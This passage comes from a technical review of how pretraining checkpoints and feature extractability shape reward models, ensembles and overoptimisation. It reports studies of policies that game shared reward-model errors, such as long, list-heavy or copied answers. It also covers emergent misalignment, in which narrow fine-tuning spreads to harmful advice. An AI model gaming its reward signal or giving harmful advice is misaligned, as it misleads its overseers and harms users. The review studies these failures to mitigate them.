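The correlations are probably somewhat inflated because the predictor and the outcome overlap. For the sentences, Lovering and colleagues estimated the target's MDL by training a classifier to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is the same distinction the fine-tuned model has to learn. However, this method and a cleaner one gave similar values on the number sequences, where both were possible. Lovering and colleagues also point out that they had not shown a causal effect, which would require changing a feature's extractability and then repeating the fine-tuning.

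### Preferences without pretraining

Some features are easier to decode from a network's activations than others, even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and passed them through two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to decode each property. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

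This order predicted what the networks learned. When colour and shape coincided perfectly in the training data, colour became much easier to decode than shape. When shape and texture coincided, shape became easier to decode than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature of the pair was harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

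A network can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more accurate one. In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits, with an easy feature that a single linear layer can compute and a hard one that requires several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Underspecification cannot explain this, because the two rules don't fit the data equally well.

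Hermann and Lampinen also measured how similarly networks from different training runs arrange the same set of images, on a scale where 1 means identically. Pairs trained to recognise shape scored 0.62 on average, and pairs trained on texture, the harder feature, scored 0.41. The networks trained on binary digits showed the same pattern. Easy features therefore make shared errors more likely, because training favours them and different runs represent them more alike.

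The preference for colour appeared in both architectures without pretraining. A similar preference in reward models would be part of the common error, because a new pretraining seed would not remove it. But earlier training can alter such preferences. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that easy features normally account for more of a network's activity than hard ones. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all the input patterns relevant to it.

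### How much pretraining a preference takes

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how pretraining changes a language model's preferences. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and included the public RoBERTa-base model, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words.

They fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks, in which a surface feature and a linguistic feature gave the same label for every training sentence. In one task, every positive example contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing". In the test sentences, the two features gave different labels. A score of 1 meant that the model had consistently followed the linguistic feature, and −1 that it had consistently followed the surface feature. In other versions of each task, between 0.1%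 and 1% of the training sentences contradicted the surface rule. Including the control tasks and three learning rates, there were 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

In the control tasks, only one feature determined the label. Nearly all the models learned nearly all the features, and only two of the linguistic features were hard to learn for models pretrained on less than 100 million words. A preference for linguistic features took much more pretraining to develop. All twelve models pretrained on less data than RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface feature when nothing contradicted it. Only RoBERTa-base had a consistent preference for the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

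The other models differed in how they responded to counterexamples. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences contradicted the surface rule. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched. More pretraining therefore had a similar effect to more counterexamples in fine-tuning, which we would expect from the two-feature example if pretraining made the linguistic features stronger. Model size also varied with the amount of pretraining text, so it may explain part of the trend.

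Most of these checkpoints had little preference for sentence length and usually followed the linguistic feature instead, even without counterexamples, though they strongly preferred capitalisation. Pretraining therefore does not always make a model favour length as a shortcut, which makes it more likely that much of the length bias in reward models comes from the preference data. But the sentences were short and differed in length by only a few words, whereas a chat assistant's responses can differ by hundreds.

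### Features that are present but underused

A model that relies on a shortcut may not represent the intended feature, or it may represent the feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to distinguish these cases. They fine-tuned a pretrained network as usual, discarded its output layer, and trained a new one on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so any improvement had to come from features it already contained.

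In one task, Waterbirds, the model had to tell water birds from land birds. In training, 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a water bird against a land background. The table gives accuracy for the group of test examples on which the model did worst, typically one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Task | Shortcut | Original output layer | Retrained output layer |
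|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Entailment, contradiction or neither (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps with typical images. The improvement on MNLI, where the model was BERT, was the smallest of the four.

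A stricter test used a network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. The network classified only 38.4% of images correctly in the group it did worst on. On images of the same birds against plain grey, it got 94% right, almost as many as a network trained without misleading backgrounds. It had learned what the birds looked like even though the background alone was enough to label every training image.

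Retraining the output layer does not always remove a model's reliance on a shortcut. Kirichenko's group also built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a second picture, and trained networks on them from scratch with the digit as the shortcut. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and the second picture was a photograph of a car or truck, they could not accurately decode which vehicle it was from the trained network, though they could decode simpler second pictures. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that the retrained models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

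How easily a feature can be extracted from a model before fine-tuning helps predict whether the model will use it, but after fine-tuning the same measure can be a poor guide to what the model does use. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used MDL to measure how easily lexical overlap and negation words could be extracted from models trained not to rely on them, and found that these shortcuts had become easier to extract.

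For reward models, Kirichenko's results suggest that some unanimous errors can be corrected without a new checkpoint. The developer needs comparisons in which the better response is not the one the shortcut favors, since training with another seed on the original data would only reproduce the same weighting. The same idea motivates attempts to remove a bias direction from a trained reward model.

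### Reading the reward from a vector or from token probabilities

The influence of a pretrained feature also depends on where in the network the reward comes from. A standard, or explicit, reward model applies an output layer to the final token's vector. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that a language model π assigns to the words of the response:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

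Here π_ref is the model before fine-tuning and β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this reward to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both types of reward model can start from the same checkpoint and use the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss, but implicit reward models tend to do worse on new data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause.

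They first worked out how one training step on a comparison affects the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. For an explicit reward model with the inherited weights frozen, the change is

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

where η is the learning rate and g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. This is the kernel formula for a trainable output layer. The score of ȳ rises if its vector is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, even if ȳ shares no words with either. What counts as similar is up to the checkpoint.

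For an implicit reward model, the corresponding formula contains extra coefficients that depend on which tokens the responses share. When two responses mean the same thing but use different words, these coefficients can be negative, so raising the reward of one can lower that of the other.

Their main theorem covers the simplest case, in which every response is a single token, the inherited features stay frozen, and both types of model can fit the training data. The language model has separate output weights for each token. Training on a comparison between two tokens changes only those tokens' weights, because all other terms cancel in the difference between their log-probabilities. Tokens that never occur in training keep their original weights, so the reward difference between any two of them stays at zero. The implicit reward model therefore scores exactly 50% on comparisons between unseen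 tokens, however long it trains.

The explicit model can do better. As training continues, the direction of its output weights approaches that of u*, the smallest vector that satisfies

u · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)] ≥ 1 for every training comparison

It eventually ranks correctly every pair that u* ranks correctly.

The theorem holds for any starting weights, so if u* ranks a pair wrongly, every run will eventually rank it wrongly too. Take the earlier two-feature checkpoint with length at scale 3, and train on comparisons in which people prefer the long, good response to the short, bad one. The two vectors differ by (1, 3), so u* is (0.1, 0.3), the same weights that gradient descent on squared error reached from zero. Every run ends up preferring the long, bad response to the short, good one, whatever its seed. Emoji never appear in the comparisons, so their effect still depends on their random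 starting weight. Real training stops long before this limit, so more of the initial randomness remains.

Razin's group updated all the weights in its experiments. In a controlled test, the group wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. It used four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three seeds. Both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction.

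The group then trained both types on six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds. The training sets were UltraFeedback, a collection of chat comparisons, and RewardMATH, which compares solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
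| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better with new wording. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did better by ten percentage points, an advantage the theory doesn't explain.

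Another experiment tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Both types of model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models classified 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but produced no correct routes.

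Two reward models can therefore share a checkpoint, data and loss and still generalise differently. In the chat and mathematics experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.2 percentage points, while the two types of reward model differed by 6 to 47 points in four of the table's six rows. In those four rows, how the model computed its reward mattered much more than the seed. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether different runs misranked the same pairs.

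### When fine-tuning on a narrow task changes general behaviour

Recent work on a different problem, emergent misalignment, directly examines why fine-tuning favors one rule over another that fits the data equally well. In emergent misalignment, a chat model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The narrow rule of giving bad financial advice and the general rule of giving harmful advice fit the training data equally well.

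In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards the narrow rule by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA. None of the 29 schedules they tested clearly produced a model that behaved better outside the training data than another model that fitted that data equally well. They also cite Soligo and others (2026), who found the general rule more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, which would make it easier to reach from this kind of checkpoint. The schedule experiment used only one model and one dataset, so it may have missed alternatives that exist with other models or datasets.

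The same group tested whether a model's activations on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. On questions not used to fit the predictor, the activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores. This worked with activations from the original pretrained model as well as from the chat model built on it. The result is only indirect evidence for inherited preferences, because activations also encode a question's topic, and any misaligned model may be more likely to give harmful answers on some topics. Different fine-tuning datasets also produced different patterns across the questions, so the checkpoint can't be the only influence.

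*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides a causal test by changing the pretraining data. The researchers built an artificial world of simple tasks, each with a normal and a misaligned version. They varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained the model to give normal answers, and then fine-tuned it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. For a task that was hard to learn, their results suggest that the misaligned behaviour spread to other domains only if the model had seen enough of it in pretraining. Training on normal answers had hidden the behaviour but apparently had not removed the features that supported it.

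### Which studies measured the features beforehand

This explanation could be circular. If "easily available" just means "whatever the network ended up using", then the claim that networks use easily available features is true by definition. This is a real risk because the terms are loosely defined. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers have formalised simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple features first or exclusively, in several different ways.

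Hermann and Lampinen avoid the circularity most clearly, though they compared only a few features. They decoded colour, shape and texture from untrained networks, and the resulting order matched how strongly the networks relied on these features after training. Lovering's group measured extractability for 20 pairs, separately from the fine-tuning it was meant to predict, but with the overlap between predictor and outcome described above. Zhang and colleagues likewise used only activations from before the narrow fine-tuning. In Razin's theorem, u* depends only on the training pairs and the checkpoint's vectors. On the paraphrase test, u* ranked all the pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others, in line with the perfect accuracy of the trained reward models.

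Warstadt's group checked beforehand only that a checkpoint could learn each feature, then inferred from the outcome which features it preferred. Kirichenko and colleagues decoded the neglected features after training. Their results show where in the network an error occurs but would not have predicted it.

A general measure of how much a checkpoint has learned cannot replace measuring the competing features themselves. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial pretraining datasets. One had many regular patterns unrelated to the later task, and the other had fewer patterns but more of the relevant kind. A score for total learned structure ranked the first dataset higher with all three seeds, but models pretrained on the second were more accurate on unfamiliar inputs with two of the three.

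None of these studies made the corresponding prediction for reward models and their best-known shortcut, length. To do so, researchers would measure how easily length and quality can be extracted from several checkpoints, predict which checkpoints will lead to reward models that overrate long, bad responses, and then train the reward models to test the prediction.

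## Reward models trained from several pretraining runs

In 2022, two researchers found that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models did little to identify where the models were wrong, and guessed that the shared checkpoint was the cause. The following year, a group at Google tested the checkpoint's effect by pretraining five checkpoints and building reward models on each.

### Disagreement as a guide to error

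Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, aimed to reduce human labelling. They calculated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years. Active learning reduces this work by having a program choose which comparisons people label. A natural choice is the comparison on which several reward models disagree most, because its label should be the most informative.

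The ensembles used small language models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble's members started from the same pretrained weights but had different random output layers, and each member trained on its own random half of the summary comparisons from Stiennon's group.

In the active-learning test, the program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested a label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels. Choosing that comparison by disagreement worked no better than choosing it at random. A similar method had helped in about three-quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017, but they had trained their networks from scratch.

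The failure could have had other causes. For example, if all the comparisons were about equally informative, no selection method would help. Gleave and Irving therefore tested directly whether disagreement tracked error. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate each ensemble's true error on every comparison. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error.

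Larger ensembles did better, and Gleave and Irving extrapolated that thousands of members might be enough. This seems doubtful. If scores are normally distributed across runs, a variance estimated from three members has a standard error as large as the variance itself, but with 42 members the standard error is only about 22% of the variance. Thousands of members would measure the spread of the run error v more precisely, but would provide no information about the checkpoint error u or the common error c.

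Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models in their ensemble were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. In their account, fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the checkpoint, but staying close also makes the reward models alike. They proposed pretraining several language models, perhaps smaller ones. They had studied only one task and one pretrained model of each size, so they could not check whether this would work.

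### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues applied the nested design from the BERT studies to reward models. They used five T5 checkpoints at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a chat assistant. The third task was to write news summaries supported by the source article. For it, the researchers trained the reward models on an entailment dataset, which labels each example separately instead of comparing examples.

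The 25 models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. At XL size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, 69.2% on the assistant's replies and 91.3% on entailment.

### A common zero point for the scores

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves a constant C(x) free for each prompt, and different runs may end up with different constants. The researchers had to account for this before comparing the models' scores.

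Suppose three reward models agree that answer A is one point better than answer B. One scores the answers 1 and 0, another 6 and 5, and the last 11 and 10. A cautious developer who takes the lowest of the three scores will get the first model's score for both answers, and one who takes the median will get the second model's. Either way, the ensemble gives the same scores as a single model. Averaging is safer, because the constant differences between the models then shift the scores of all answers to the prompt by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

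Eisenstein's group removed this freedom by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01

The penalty is smallest when the constant makes the two scores add up to zero. In the example, all three models would score A at +0.5 and B at −0.5. A score of zero means roughly "average for this prompt", at least on prompts that resemble the training data. The entailment models didn't need the penalty, because a label for a single example already fixes the level of its score.

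### How much of a gain other models confirm

The main experiment measured how highly reward models score responses selected by other reward models. One model selected the response it scored highest out of n, and the other 24 models then scored that response. Four of the 24 were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint as the selecting model, and 20 were fine-tuned from other checkpoints.

With XL models and Reddit summaries, an unselected summary scored 0.673 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.881 under the reward model that picked it, a gain of 2.208. It scored 2.631 under reward models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with different seeds, so changing the fine-tuning seed removed 0.250 of the gain (11%). It scored 2.349 under reward models from other checkpoints, so changing the pretraining seed as well removed another 0.282 (13%). The remaining 1.676 (76%) persisted after both changes.

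The table gives the same breakdown for all three sizes and for the chat assistant, where the largest n was 32.

| Task | Size | Lost with a new fine-tuning seed | Also lost with a new pretraining seed | Confirmed across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, n = 64 | Base | 6% | 15% | 80% |
| Summaries, n = 64 | Large | 8% | 19% | 74% |
| Summaries, n = 64 | XL | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Assistant, n = 32 | Base | 8% | 14% | 78% |
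| Assistant, n = 32 | Large | 10% | 11% | 79% |
| Assistant, n = 32 | XL | 11% | 8% | 81% |

These percentages can also be read as shares of variance. If two models' scores for responses to the same prompt are jointly normal, with equal spread and correlation ρ, a response that one model scores t points above average will score ρt above average with the other, for any n. The confirmed fraction of the gain is therefore ρ. For XL models on summaries, ρ is about 0.89 within a checkpoint and 0.76 across checkpoints. Run error then makes up 11% of the variance in scores, checkpoint error 13%, and true quality and common error together 76%.

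The data fit this reading well. At n = 2, the three shares for XL models on summaries were already 10%, 14% and 76%, so searching through 64 responses instead of two barely changed them. The normal model also predicts how often two judges will prefer the same one of two responses:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

At n = 2, the correlations were 0.899 within a checkpoint and 0.764 across checkpoints. These correlations give rates of 85.6% and 77.7%, compared with measured rates of 85.9% and 78.1%.

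The 76% could be mostly real quality or could contain a large common error, and training more T5 seeds would not settle which. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves this. Adding any property of the responses, such as length, to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so whether length was part of the quality or the error cannot be determined from the scores alone.

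In the BERT experiments, most of the disagreement on individual test items came from the fine-tuning seed. For these reward models, the pretraining seed accounts for 53% to 73% of the seed-related variance on summaries and 41% to 64% on the assistant's replies. Its share is smallest at XL size for both tasks, because the variance due to the fine-tuning seed grows with model size. The reason for that growth is unclear, but all three sizes used the same learning rate for these two tasks, so fine-tuning may have been noisier in the larger models. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate to models with tens of billions of parameters.

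### Different winners, different policies

Small differences in scores can change which response a user sees. Two XL reward models from the same checkpoint picked the same summary out of 64 in 43.3% of cases, while two from different checkpoints did so in 26.2%. Random picks would agree in 1.6% of cases. Base-size models agreed more often than XL models when they shared a checkpoint (58.9%), but only slightly more often when they didn't (30.3%).

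Several of the 64 summaries may be almost equally good, so a different winner isn't necessarily worse. But the disagreement between reward models means that a policy trained on one model's choices will learn partly from that model's individual errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked agreement between reward models during reinforcement learning on the summarisation task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with each reward model and measured the correlation between pairs of rankings. The correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower for reward models fine-tuned from different checkpoints than for those fine-tuned from the same one. They concluded that reward models disagree more as the policy moves away from the preference data.

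The correlation may also have fallen partly because a heavily optimised policy often writes similar summaries, which are hard to rank consistently. It can drop for this reason even if the errors in the scores don't grow.

### Two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein's group then compared single reward models with ensembles of five. A fine-tuning ensemble contained five models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and a pretraining ensemble contained one model from each of the five checkpoints. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The differences between these methods were generally small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

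To evaluate the results, they fine-tuned Google's larger public T5-XXL model on the same preferences. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the best-of-n response higher than an ordinary response from the starting policy, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for the assistant. The ensembles use the mean score.

| Task | Size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble | Predicted ratio | Actual ratio |
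|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Summaries | Large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 29% | 23% |
| Summaries | XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 47% | 45% |
| Assistant | Base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 36% | 38% |
| Assistant | Large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 48% | 41% |
| Assistant | XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 59% | 60% |

The last two columns test whether the variance shares explain these results. A fine-tuning ensemble of five removes four-fifths of the variance of v, while a pretraining ensemble removes four-fifths of the variance of both u and v. If the improvement is proportional to the variance removed, the fine-tuning ensemble should achieve this fraction of the pretraining ensemble's improvement:

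Var(v) / (Var(u) + Var(v))

The predicted ratio comes from the reward models' scores for one another's choices, and the actual ratio comes from T5-XXL's average scores for the selected responses. The two ratios differ by at most seven percentage points, so the simple split into checkpoint error and run error describes best-of-n selection quite accurately.

The same variances show how little a fine-tuning ensemble adds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* defines the effective size of an ensemble of J models whose errors have an average correlation ρ as

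J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For summaries, five reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models at XL size and 1.3 at base size, excluding the common error.

Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. The next table shows the average score T5-XXL gave the assistant's replies after training against base-size reward models, again with mean scores for the ensembles.

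| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to its starting point, and the choice of reward model hardly matters. With the weakest penalty in the table, replies got much worse under the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble. They declined less under the pretraining ensemble, but the policy's score still fell from 1.75 to 1.22, so it was overoptimised too.

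These base-size results are the most favourable to pretraining ensembles. With XL reward models and a penalty weight of 0.01, the assistant scores were 2.25 for a single model, 2.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 2.65 for the pretraining ensemble. The summary scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so changing the pretraining seed added almost nothing. When the median was used instead of the mean, changing the seed raised the summary score from 2.21 to 2.43. The policies had also moved different distances from their starting point, so a single penalty weight doesn't give a complete comparison.

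On the news-summary task, both kinds of ensemble improved only slightly on single models. The researchers suspected that every reward model for that task rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries. This was one of several behaviors that persisted when the pretraining seed changed.

### How far the evidence goes

The experiment directly supports Gleave and Irving's guess that a shared checkpoint makes reward models more alike. It uses real human preferences for two of its tasks, and the effect appears at every model size. It is less certain how well the numbers carry over to current reward models.

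All the models were versions of T5, a design from 2019, and the largest had 3 billion parameters. Each size had only five pretraining runs, so the checkpoint shares are rough estimates. The pretraining seed also affected which text each model saw, so the 13% for XL summaries reflects both different starting weights and different samples from the corpus.

The evaluator, T5-XXL, is a more serious limitation. It was trained on the same preference data and pretraining corpus as the smaller reward models. If those models all overrate a certain kind of response, T5-XXL will probably score the error as an improvement. An earlier test by Bai and colleagues (2022) has a similar problem. They trained one reward model to guide a policy and another, on separate preference data, to measure the result. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining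 data, so the test may have understated reward hacking.

PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on the preference data, provided a partial check by comparing responses from the XL experiments. In best-of-n, it preferred responses selected by either kind of ensemble to those selected by single reward models. The pretraining ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tuning ensemble for summaries (p < 0.001), but not for the assistant task. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's scores had, which suggests that those scores were too high.

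### A more hopeful result

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had concluded in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles of reward models differing only in their fine-tuning seed could practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. They built reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each ensemble had five members.

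The study followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and later measured the quality of the selected responses. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to simulate disagreement between people.

Besides the mean, they tried two cautious ways to combine the scores. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance between members:

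R = mean − λ · variance

With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither cautious method showed overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

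The runs were also underspecified. In one group of 44-million-parameter models, the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did. A developer who chose the model with the lowest validation loss could therefore have picked one that led to overoptimisation.

The conclusions probably differ mainly because the labels come from different sources. As in Gao's experiments, any mistake the smaller models learn from the gold model's labels counts as true quality. The random label flips don't imitate this kind of error, because they favour no particular type of response. They mostly add noise that each run fits differently, which averaging or a variance penalty can reduce.

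Errors peculiar to the Pythia checkpoint were less hidden, because the gold model was not built on Pythia and these errors should have lowered the gold score. The cautious ensembles evidently kept them from causing a visible decline in best-of-n, but the study used only one checkpoint per size, so it couldn't show how much better a pretraining ensemble would have done.

The training procedures differed too. Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000 steps and plotted the gold score as training progressed. Eisenstein's group trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty weight, roughly to convergence. They argue that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have exploited the reward model as much as it could at that distance from its starting point. Shorter training can't be the whole explanation, because Coste's group found that their ensemble results also held over 10,000 steps.

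The variance penalty keeps the policy away from responses on which the reward models disagree. In the experiments with noisy labels, disagreement between the reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean score, but only about 20% with the penalty. The penalty does not keep the policy away from responses that all the models overrate, because their scores for those responses hardly vary.

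The sample answers in the paper show that a stable gold score doesn't guarantee accuracy. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with the variance penalty correctly named Seattle–Tacoma but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles south. This error may come from the small policy's lack of knowledge rather than from the reward models. A policy trained on a single reward model gave a long, repetitive answer.

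### Ensembles since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the full grid of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds with reward models built on a current language model. Most later work has instead reduced the computing resources that ensembles need by sharing more of the network, as in the weight averaging of Ramé and colleagues.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) goes further by putting three output layers on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter network, which also reduced overoptimisation compared with a single output layer. The gold model was a larger member of the same OPT family, so the experiment could easily have missed errors typical of that family. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten output layers to Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned Google model, and freezes everything else, so only 20,480 parameters differ between the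 ten reward models. Their disagreement can reveal uncertainty about how to weight the inherited features, but not errors in the features themselves.

A few studies combine reward models that differ in more than their random seed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) combined reward models that had learned from preference data collected at different stages of training. The methods of combining them performed similarly, but combining helped reward models with 160 million parameters more than those with 70 million.

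*BaseReward* (2025) reports a gain from adding a different base model to an ensemble that scores responses to both text and images. Adding a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. However, the added model was trained only on text, so the gain may come from specialisation as well as from the different checkpoint.

Evaluators from different families can still share many errors. In an audit of five evaluators from three families, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found that four of them were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the audit measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error common to all the evaluators. Both of the audit's two-member ensembles came from a single family, so it couldn't test whether mixing families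 helps.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found that the choice of base model can change performance by up to 14%. However, base models differ in much more than their pretraining seeds.

A repeat of the seed experiment could use existing models. Eisenstein's group released all 15 of its T5 checkpoints, and the PolyPythias are also public, though all of these models are small by current standards.

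## Errors that remain when the pretraining seed changes

Averaging reward models from five pretraining runs removed much of the error that came from the checkpoint but did not reduce some other errors. To find these, Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy on each of the five reward models and another on the mean of their scores. They then compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and looked for features that had become far more or far less common.

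In the chat task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. After training, they made up about half of all answers under three of the five reward models and under the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. They also copied much more from the post. News summaries from models trained for factual consistency became shorter under every reward model and lost most of their specific detail, measured by how often they contained numbers.

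For the news summaries, unlike in the other cases, the reward models may have scored factual consistency correctly. A summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source. People would still judge it a poor summary, so the high score counts as a shared error, but the error comes from using factual consistency as the only reward.

These figures describe the policies' answers, which depend on more than the reward models. All the policies for a task started from the same language model, and reinforcement learning can more easily strengthen habits that model already has. The reward models also did not all produce the list result. If three of the five led to lists in half of all answers and the other two did not, the preference for lists probably depends partly on the checkpoint and partly on something all five share. The ensemble had the same problem because averaging preserves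 any strong preference that most of its members share.

### Three explanations

The preference data may reward the shortcut, for example if people tend to choose longer summaries. This would be a structural failure in D'Amour's sense.

A second possibility is that all the checkpoints learned similar features. The five T5 models had the same architecture, training objective and pretraining corpus. They may all represent length more strongly than quality, in which case fine-tuning would favour length in all of them even if the preference data favoured neither.

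Eisenstein and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the reward models extrapolate in the same way. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, and optimisation moves the policy into that region. A simple calculation shows why disagreement gives little protection there. Suppose each extra unit of length adds m points to the score on average, with a standard deviation of s between reward models. For a response t units longer than usual, a cautious ensemble that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean adds

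mt − st = (m − s)t

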